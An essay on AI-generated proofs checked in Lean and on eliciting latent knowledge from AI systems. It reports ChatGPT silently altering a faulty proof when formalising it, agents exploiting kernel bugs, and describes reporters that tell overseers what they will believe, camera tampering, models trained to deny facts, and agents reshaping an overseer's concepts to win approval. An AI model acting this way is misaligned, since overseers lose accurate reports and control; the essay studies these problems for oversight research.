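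Predicting a system's output shows only that a person knows what the system will do. Someone who could always predict which answers Gemma would rate highly would know its standards without having any reason to adopt them. In chess, a stronger program or further analysis can show whether the predicted move is good.

These tests need many more puzzles than four world-class players have time to solve. Suppose random positions alone would have raised scores to 35%, and the concepts raised them to 47%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, each group would need to solve about 260 puzzles, five times as many as the grandmasters solved in the third phase. Less famous grandmasters could solve that many, and the concepts would probably be just as new to them.

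## The AI proofs of Navier–Stokes blow-up and the Riemann Hypothesis

A chess player who doesn't understand the idea behind one of AlphaZero's moves can still use a stronger program to check whether the move is good. Mathematicians have a more reliable check for proofs, because Lean can verify an argument that nobody has read. In the autumn of 2026 they used it on AI proofs of two famous open problems, Navier–Stokes blow-up in fluid dynamics and the Riemann Hypothesis about prime numbers. Many mathematicians accepted both results while experts were still struggling to follow either proof.

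### What a Lean check certifies

A Lean file contains the statement of a claimed theorem and a proof of it. Most of the Lean software helps people or AI systems write the proof and expands their shortcuts into tiny logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks those steps against the rules of logic. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about its business.

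Every term in a Lean proof is defined from a few basic notions, so writing out a proof in full in Lean only adds steps. Lean therefore gives overseers what they need when an argument has too many steps to follow, but it doesn't help if they have misread the conclusion.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends asking four questions about such a check, especially if an AI wrote the code. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile, meaning Lean processes all of it without errors? Does it prove that statement and not some other one? Does it exploit a bug to get past Lean's kernel?

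Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be worse. If someone accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a, aⁿ + bⁿ would always be larger than cⁿ, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something that still looked like Fermat's theorem.

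An expert can catch this in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. In 2026 Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. An overseer could have the same trouble with a conclusion that an agent stated in its own terms. Lean could confirm that the conclusion followed from the definitions, but the overseer would still have to learn what the definitions meant.

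The question about bugs became pressing in August 2026. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in it, including in the kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under close supervision, along with a proof that this kernel cannot accept a proof of a contradiction as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked Claude's proof, which is somewhat circular. But other people wrote two of the remaining kernels, and a false proof would have to pass all of them.

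### A paper that experts could not follow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out calm to reach infinite speed in a finite time, a breakdown they call blow-up. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had found a case of blow-up in a fluid acted on by an outside force. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and Lean code that compiles.

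Few mathematicians thought the result was wrong, but those who tried to read the paper told NPR that they learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his research at Brown University, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem, called the paper terribly written.

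These complaints are about the writing and come from people who knew the subject well. If missing concepts had been the obstacle, we would expect readers to say they couldn't understand some central notion. Gómez-Serrano seems to have understood the individual parts but not why they were there.

Another result that came out at the same time supports this diagnosis. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI heavily to prove blow-up for several related equations. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas by phone to Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, and Tao (2026) then summarized the strategy in a paragraph on Mastodon. You start with a flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple. The flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates, just before blow-up, and then you add a finer ripple to that. Tao said that Diego Córdoba and Luis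 Martínez-Zoroa had already developed this approach and that the new proof pushes it further.

So a conversation was enough to convey the main ideas, though Tao is not a typical listener, and OpenAI's argument may differ from the one he heard about. Alpöge and Buckmaster had also spent weeks reworking their AI-generated arguments into an acceptable form. Buckmaster still wasn't happy with the paper, but said its introduction contained all the key ideas.

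### Two proofs of the same theorem

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code contain different arguments, so readers trying to understand the paper can't trust every line of it just because the code compiles.

One of their examples is a lemma that solves an auxiliary equation and limits how large the first m derivatives of the solution can be (a derivative measures how fast something changes, a second derivative how fast that rate changes, and so on). The proof in the paper requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the proof in the code requires m + 5 because it sums a different infinite series. The code's lemma is therefore weaker, though evidently strong enough for the final theorem. In another step, about the fluid's pressure, the paper and the code use different arguments and get different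 bounds, which are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example of this. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because when x is 0, the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code compiled. Someone who knew only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was right.

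They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In general, resolving the ambiguities in a text is even harder than deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, a problem that no program can solve in every case. But people can still compare a single paper with its code, as these three did.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Other papers have mismatches too. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did.

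An agent that supplies a verified conclusion and an explanation of it could mislead an overseer in the same way. The verification covers only the conclusion. The explanation may be easy to follow but wrong, or may describe reasoning that nobody has checked.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, blow-up without outside force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the strategy as broadly clear and expected by experts. The strategy is to find an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies close by. Tao adds that the paper still needs proper rewriting. A few days later, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, the team had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

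### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released a second result on the same day, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The true count is sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann related the size of these deviations to the zeros of a function, which are the inputs where it equals zero. These inputs are complex numbers, which we can picture as points on a plane. Some of the zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all the others lie on the vertical line at ½. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that if he was right, the true count deviates from the estimate as little as possible.

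Mathematicians easily understood Alpöge's conclusion because it uses only concepts they have had since the nineteenth century, and most of them already believed it. But he posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files instead of an ordinary proof.

Alpöge wrote in the note that he had chosen the approach and that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* also reports a footnote in which he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his account of those parts drew on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". So the proof's human author did not fully understand it when it came out.

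The day after the release, maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several kernels written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

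The checks on the proof are very strong evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran some of them, put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero, according to Xataka. The Clay Mathematics Institute will take longer to decide because its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains.

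Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aims to prove a generalized version of the hypothesis without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, and that Vakil had meant to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. People could be almost sure that Alpöge's proof was right but had no argument to read, and Masullo's draft gave them an argument without that assurance.

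### What made the Riemann proof hard to follow

The proof's length was an obvious obstacle, but much of it turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo confirms the shorter proof on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He and his collaborators compiled it, compared its five theorems with the original ones, and checked it with six kernels, all of which accepted it. Sutherland's separate checks also passed.

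ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers found the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. A number theorist who already knows those theories wouldn't have to read the code for them.

The code was also badly written, and only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments. Alpöge accepted the criticism, writing that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He also said the 250,000-page figure for a written version, which newspapers had repeated, was a joke. ITHome had used that figure to estimate that the short version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, so its estimate is unreliable.

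It is harder to determine whether anyone lacked the concepts. In March 2026, months before the proof, Tao told an interviewer, in a remark quoted by Understanding AI, that mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann Hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. On the day of the release, he wrote that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern developments in two existing fields, arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which is a set of conjectures connecting number theory with the study of highly symmetric functions. Tao called this a very initial analysis, but the accounts others have published since mostly agree with it.

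Sergei Stepanov used a similar idea in 1969 to prove a similar result for polynomials, which behave much like whole numbers in some ways. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting a tenfold root as ten. So if you can construct one with a tenfold root at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians can use calculus to detect repeated roots of polynomials, but there is no obvious way to do calculus on whole numbers.

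Alpöge and Claude found a substitute. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes a 15-step explanation by Rubinstein, in which the proof constructs objects that are divisible by very large numbers but can't be very large themselves. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰, for example, is either 0 or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size. To get so much divisibility, the proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, which are a known way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. According to the note, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, Claude suggested that the chain for a sum over primes up to X should have √X lifts. For primes up to a million, that is a thousand lifts.

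The hard part of the proof is establishing an upper bound on how far certain sums over primes can exceed their expected value. For primes up to x, the bound is roughly the square root of x. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes how the hypothesis follows. A zero to the right of the line at ½ would make the sums swing by a larger power of x, such as x^0.6, which eventually exceeds the bound. So there are no zeros on the right, and a known symmetry of the function rules out zeros on the left.

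This proof seems to connect existing ideas in a new way, which is the second of Tao's two possibilities. The solvers of the matchstick puzzles also had every concept they needed but lacked a way of combining them. But a number theorist may need years to learn the existing concepts in this proof. Filippo Nuccio, a mathematician who looked at the argument early on, said that it seemed to draw on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Mathematicians collectively know all of those concepts, but probably nobody knows all of them well. Filling these gaps is slow, but teachers know how to do it.

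Understanding the hard part could still require a concept that nobody has yet. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, and it reduces the central limit to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. The Lean check covers only the code, not the hypotheses as the guide words them, so some of the hypotheses could be wrong even though the Lean proof is valid. If someone proved one of them in Lean, and specialists in the relevant theories still couldn't see why it is true after a detailed explanation, that would be a sign that they need a concept they don't have.

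### Shortening a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians often show they have understood a long proof by finding a short one. One paper in OpenAI's October release took 49 pages to prove a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, called OpenAI's papers on it horribly written, and a few weeks later said he could summarize the argument in half a page. Both remarks come second-hand from Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

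If the report is accurate, Radziwiłł cut the argument to half a page, about a hundredth of its original length. That leaves no room to introduce unfamiliar concepts, so the argument presumably uses ones that number theorists already have. The original would then be hard to read because it is long and badly written. But a summary can leave out details that a complete proof needs. Radziwiłł may also have learned, during his weeks of work on the proof, a way of thinking that readers need to follow the short version. His colleagues might then find it no easier than the long one.

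Sernau and Claude shortened the Riemann proof by a larger factor, but this is much weaker evidence that anyone understood it. Deleting unused code would have saved only about 8%, so they wrote out the definitions in full, looked for simplifications across the resulting long argument, and then reintroduced definitions. They also replaced some parts with new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and its documentation, and according to the project's description, no mathematician has read the proof through.

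A shorter proof is not always easier to read, either. Sernau's team published a second edition for human readers, with explanations and a clearer structure. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the edition Claude had shortened.

A proof shortened by a person is better evidence of understanding, because someone who cuts 48 pages has to know which steps matter. Gómez-Serrano couldn't tell which ones did from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. A stronger test would be to ask the person to rebuild the full argument from the short version, or to apply its main idea to another problem. The grandmasters took a test like the second one when they had to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

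On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider class of functions. An independent check found that the new code compiles but assumes three outside results. Root.cz reports that people still had to confirm that these assumptions match the published theorems. Even if the extension is correct, we would learn little from it about human understanding unless people had found it.

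Other people are trying to turn the Lean code into something they can read. By 1 December two long expositions had appeared, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, both written largely with AI, and nobody had reviewed either in full. Their arguments could differ from the Lean code, the same fault that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's paper. This risk didn't exist when Alpöge released only code. Rubinstein deals with it by listing what he hasn't proved and which inputs he takes from the Lean code.

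### From a proof to a part of mathematics

In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages. Mathematicians generate a proof, verify it and explain it, and then the community digests the result and absorbs it into theory and teaching. Superinteressante reports that Tao thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't do the other three alone. The table applies his stages to the two proofs as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

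| Stage | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Alpöge's Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | 88 hours | Months of work by Alpöge and Claude |
| Verifying | Lean accepts the code, which differs from the paper | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day |
| Explaining | A paper that experts found unreadable | Partial guides, written largely with AI |
| Digesting | Mathematicians were still trying to follow it in late October | Barely begun |
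| Absorbing | No sign of it yet | No sign of it yet |

The first two stages used to take much longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement packs equal spheres more tightly than the one grocers use for oranges. The proof relied on extensive computer calculations, and after four years its twelve referees were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then organized a project to check it by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014 and took about 20 years of human work, according to The Indian Express. The Lean check of Alpöge's proof took about a day.

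How fast the later stages go seems to depend on how much work people put in. On 20 November Tao listed three new results, from most to least digested by mathematicians. The first was a proof of blow-up without an outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and it came with a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes result without an outside force was second, and the Riemann proof was last. The order probably reflects how far Alpöge and his co-authors had got in turning the AI output into something they could explain. AI's involvement doesn't account for it, because he used AI heavily on all three. The problems also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough.

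Asking an AI for help may speed up the explanation stage. Instead of reading AI-written papers directly, Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales has a machine explain the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. Superinteressante contrasts him with Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician in France who gave up on one of Claude's papers after two hours because it was too complicated. Kerr's method might have helped Lamzouri if the trouble was bad writing. It is also safer than only reading an explanation, since Kerr would probably notice a gap when he tried to work out the details.

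Mathematicians can already use the Riemann Hypothesis without understanding the proof. Many published theorems begin by assuming it or its generalized version, and Alpöge's code proves both, so mathematicians can now drop the assumption from much of that work. Nobody has to know what a theta lift is to do this. In the same way, an overseer who needs only the truth of a conclusion could rely on a formal check, provided that people can write the conclusion down precisely and have verified that the formal version means what they intended. (Many decisions don't allow this, because no formal checker can settle them.)

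Mathematicians can't yet use the ideas in the proof on other problems. Tao has used the word "penumbra" for the additional insight people gain by doing the work themselves, and he thinks a machine-generated proof can be entirely correct and still lack it. A person who works on a problem for months learns why several approaches fail and which steps matter. Some of this knowledge usually ends up in the paper, and new concepts may also come from it.

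In a lecture at Caltech in October, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding area and are not themselves the destination. He warned that if AI reaches the answers too quickly, mathematicians may never explore other approaches or find the ideas those approaches would have produced. But mathematicians could still explore a problem after it is solved. They have some reason to do so with the Riemann Hypothesis, because nobody yet fully understands the proof, although it is correct.

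## An AI that must report in its overseer's own concepts

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone understood its proof, because people had stated it in concepts they already had. An overseer who asks an AI agent whether a plan is safe also wants an answer in familiar concepts, but the agent may have worked out the plan in very different ones. AI researchers call the categories a model or person uses to represent the world an ontology. For several years they have looked for a way to get true answers from a model whose ontology differs from ours.

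### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI operates the vault's doors, locks and other machinery to protect a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. Many of the AI's plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, so people judge them by their results. The AI's predictor takes a possible plan and the camera footage so far, and predicts the video the camera would record next. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly.

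A plan can earn a high rating by protecting the diamond, but also by swapping it for a fake or tampering with the camera. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a plan that fools all of them. But the predictor probably couldn't predict the video correctly in such a case unless its calculations somehow reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They don't have a formal definition of knowledge, but roughly, the predictor knows a fact if some feature of its calculations correlates with the fact and makes its predictions more accurate. They want to train another part, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

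The owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor may have no variable for the diamond's location, and may instead keep track of what is at each point in space. A good reporter would find the point where the diamond is and check which of the owner's descriptions fits that point. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

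Training one is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, such as those where a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. Another kind of reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. It would score as well as the translator on scenes people judge correctly, and higher on scenes they misjudge, because it copies their mistakes. If a thief then steals the diamond but the video still shows it in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

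Christiano and colleagues considered whether better-informed people would solve this. A person could run the vault, try to fool the others and then supply the correct answers. A reporter that simulated ordinary viewers would get the scenes that fooled them wrong, but one that simulated an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every weakness a person could think of, would get them right. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

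AI assistants could teach people the physics. Christiano and colleagues see a problem with this even if the assistants are honest and competent. A network learns by gradient descent, which adjusts its numbers little by little to reduce its errors, while people learn by argument and experiment. Nothing guarantees that people can keep up using similar resources. For example, training a program that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources than training one that only predicts its shape.

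People could also adopt whichever model predicts best, without discovering it themselves. But that model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so someone using it could predict the video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They compare it to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. We might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts of the program correspond to familiar things. Those figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, people could learn the new concepts, though slowly.

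A mismatch might be fairly orderly, as when an AI thinks in atoms and people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, where people would not recognize the AI's categories as concepts at all. They point out that researchers understand only part of what goes on inside a language model. But the rest may just be hard to find rather than alien. Researchers did recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network.

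### What researchers have tried

If a reporter's answers don't reveal whether it is translating the predictor's calculations or simulating a human, its complexity might. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, so one might penalize complicated reporters. But if the predictor is large enough, translating its calculations could be even more complicated than imitating a person.

One might instead reward reporters that rely on early stages of the predictor's calculations. The predictor works out that a theft has happened before it works out what the video will show, so the translator can answer sooner. Christiano and colleagues reply with the case of a robber who first rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain what the owner will believe but not what will happen, so the reward would favor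 a reporter that answers "safe" whether or not the diamond is later stolen.

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that published their report, offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One family of proposals used continuity. In one example, a series of thieves put a fake picture in front of the camera, each faster than the last, until one does it between two frames. The situation barely changes from the fastest detected attempt to the slowest undetected one, so a translator's answers should barely change, while a simulator's answer would jump from "stolen" to "safe". But we have to measure how much the situation has changed by looking inside the predictor, where a small change may mean a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stored its information as sentences, adding the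 word "not" to one could reverse its meaning.

Each of these objections describes a predictor, however unlikely, for which a method would fail. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that worked on today's AI would break down soon after AI overtook people. Under this standard, a method's failure is only weak evidence that real reporters would lie. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting the standard exists. The Alignment Research Center has since turned to formal explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs.

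The simplest way to find out what a model thinks is to ask it, which EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the most common approach. *Split Personality Training* (2026) lists several alternatives, including probes, which are simple formulas that extract an answer from a network's activations. In one study, probes recovered correct answers even when the model's own output was wrong. Other researchers trained a second network to put activations into words.

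In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact and deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. Writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue exposed the secret most effectively. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive.

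These results suggest that models often contain correct information that they leave out of their answers. But researchers can only count a success if they know the right answer and can state it in familiar concepts, such as that a user is female. So the experiments test whether we can get a model to disclose a fact, and are much weaker evidence about whether we can translate one from unfamiliar concepts.

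*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get truthful answers beyond what people can check. During training, researchers tell the model how good its evaluator is, varying the quality, and hope that it will then answer truthfully when told its evaluator is ideal. But nobody can supply an ideal evaluator's ratings in training, so the model has to extrapolate, and it could do so to the truth or to what a somewhat better-informed person would believe.

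### Evidence for a hypothesis nobody has thought of

Without a reliable reporter, the owner of the vault has to judge from other evidence. Suppose the owner has considered two hypotheses. In A, the diamond is safe and the camera works. In B, a thief has interfered with the camera in one of the ways the owner knows about. The owner's credence, or degree of belief, is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. But the truth is C, in which someone has corrupted the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that the owner has never heard of.

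The usual way to learn from evidence is Bayes' rule. You multiply your credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the camera's log shows a strange pattern of errors, with a probability of 0.001 under A, 0.002 under B and 0.9 under C. The owner, who considers only A and B, calculates 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for A and 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008 for B, which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57. The owner's credence in B, a familiar kind of theft, has risen from 0.4, although the evidence fits C almost perfectly.

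No other evidence would help, because the owner's credences in A and B always add up to 1. The owner may notice that the log was very improbable under both hypotheses and suspect that something is missing, but the rule gives no credence to a hypothesis that isn't on the list. The owner could set aside 0.1 in advance for "something else", leaving 0.54 for A and 0.36 for B. To update that 0.1, however, the owner would need to know how probable the errors are if something else is true, which depends on what it is.

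Now the agent tells the owner about C. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, reverse Bayesianism, under which the old hypotheses keep their ratio when a new one is added. If C gets 0.5, A falls to 0.3 and B to 0.2, still three to two. If C gets 0.1, A and B get 0.54 and 0.36, and if C gets 0.9, they get 0.06 and 0.04. All three distributions obey the rule, and the owner's old beliefs don't determine which one to adopt.

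The owner's starting probability for C often matters less once more evidence comes in. If the agent had described C before the errors appeared, an owner who gave it a probability of 0.01 would have raised that to about 0.87 on seeing them, and one who gave it 0.5 would have raised that above 0.99. If the agent describes C only afterwards, it may have tailored C to fit the errors, so the owner should ask for a new prediction. The starting probability matters most for decisions the owner has to make before more evidence arrives.

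This arithmetic shows that evidence can be useless to someone who has never thought of the right hypothesis, but not that the hypothesis takes long to learn. The owner already knows what memory and corruption are, so one sentence about transistors is probably enough to add C to the list. Someone who never thought of writing two equals signs in a matchstick puzzle could probably also learn the idea in one sentence.

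Reverse Bayesianism also assumes that A and B keep their meanings. This fails for a Newtonian whose two hypotheses are that the front spark struck the train first and that it did not. After learning relativity, the Newtonian can't keep the old ratio of their probabilities, because neither hypothesis has a definite meaning without a reference frame. When new concepts conflict with old ones, the old beliefs are even less of a guide to what to believe afterwards.

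### Do some AI conclusions have to wait?

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligent system will inevitably make some decisions that nobody can ever understand. He imagines a network that decides on a mortgage by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that also affected the decision, while a full list of facts and weights is just a copy of the network.

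This is a good argument against an explanation that is both complete and short. But the applicant's income and debts are familiar concepts, so the obstacle is the number of steps. The lender may also need to know much less than a complete account would include, such as whether the decision would change if the applicant earned more.

Yampolskiy also argues that people can't understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score mostly reflects how a person ranks among other people, and on the usual scale we would expect only about one person in 10²³ to score above 250. The lack of such scores follows from how the scale works, and isn't evidence about whether any concept requires one.

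In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) thinks AI may produce theories that predict experiments very accurately but rest on intermediate steps that no person chose. Scientists could then use the theories but not argue about them, extend them or tell when they stop working. He compares this to a chess program whose moves grandmasters trust but can't explain. However, four grandmasters got noticeably better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after studying a few examples, which weakens the analogy.

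Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, raise the possibility that AI systems will use new mathematics to make discoveries that they can explain to one another but not to people. They mention that cooperating programs can drift from ordinary language into their own codes. They call the idea provocative but still think physics needs explicit theories that an experiment could refute. When a theory fails, physicists can ask which of its principles is wrong, but a program that only predicts can just be retrained.

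So far these are expectations. Nobody has produced an AI conclusion known to be correct that people have failed to understand after years of trying. A conclusion people could never understand would also be a different problem from one that takes years to understand, because no amount of teaching would help.

An overseer can often avoid both problems, because the practical consequences of a conclusion may be easy to state in concepts the overseer already has. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Suppose the AI tells them to wash their hands after touching a sick person, even if the air smells clean. They have no concept that makes sense of the advice, but they can have half the households follow it and compare how many people fall ill in each half. Medicine has worked this way too. Heidari and Mohseni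 (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and that they still use lithium without one.

Christiano and colleagues rely on much the same idea when they limit the reporter to narrow elicitation. It has to answer questions that the owner already understands and that have unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, but it doesn't have to explain viruses. They expect this to be enough for safety, because once it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. Their research programme therefore sets aside conclusions that need new concepts. If a Newtonian asked which spark really came first, even an honest reporter could not answer properly.

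An overseer can't always judge a conclusion from its consequences stated in old terms. They can't test an action that can happen only once, or whose effects appear after decades. The old terms may also leave out a consequence that matters. People who believed that bad air caused disease might never ask whether a healthy-looking traveller could carry it to another town.

The best argument that some conclusions have to wait for new concepts comes from questions about what is good. Christiano and colleagues give the example of whether an alien form of life matters morally, which people may not yet have the concepts to decide. No prediction can settle this, because the question isn't about what will happen. An AI could help by describing in familiar words how such a creature behaves, but the overseer might not know which facts were relevant.

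This supports a limited version of the claim that some conclusions require slowly learning new concepts, but leaves open the strong version, that no amount of explanation in old concepts could ever be enough. An overseer who only has to approve an action with quick, measurable effects will rarely need to learn new concepts. Someone who wants to know why the action works, or has to decide whether an unfamiliar outcome is worth having, may need to.

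### "You lack the concepts"

An agent that responds to a veto with "you lack the concepts to understand this" may be right, but a mistaken or deceptive agent can say the same. If an overseer thinks a conclusion is 70% likely to be correct, and agents give this reply equally often whether they are right or wrong, the overseer's estimate should stay at 70%. If agents give it in 30% of cases when they are wrong and 20% when they are right, the estimate should fall to about 61%. Agents probably give it more often when they are wrong, because they have fewer good reasons to offer.

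The reply is also hard to criticize, because the agent can treat each new objection as another sign that the overseer lacks the concepts. The reply becomes useful when the agent says which concept is missing and what learning it would let the overseer do.

Teaching the overseer a new concept is also dangerous because it changes what they count as a good reason, so an overseer who then approves the conclusion is judging partly by standards that the agent supplied. A human simulator works out what the diamond's owner will believe and says it. An agent rewarded whenever its overseer ends a lesson satisfied would instead change the overseer's beliefs until they agreed with its answer. Neither agent has to check whether the diamond is there. The second agent need not intend to deceive anyone, since training would favour whatever lessons left people convinced. Yampolskiy warns that an AI could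 also tailor an explanation to a particular listener's limitations.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar danger with the example of a ten-second advertisement, chosen for you by a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips. Five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips, and when you look back over your reasoning, nothing seems wrong. They propose comparing you with versions of yourself who saw other advertisements, which you would have thought equally harmless beforehand. If almost all of them think paperclips are a poor use of a life, you have reason to distrust your conclusion, even if you can't find the mistake. This comparison requires an AI that can truthfully report what those other versions would think, and getting one may itself be hard.

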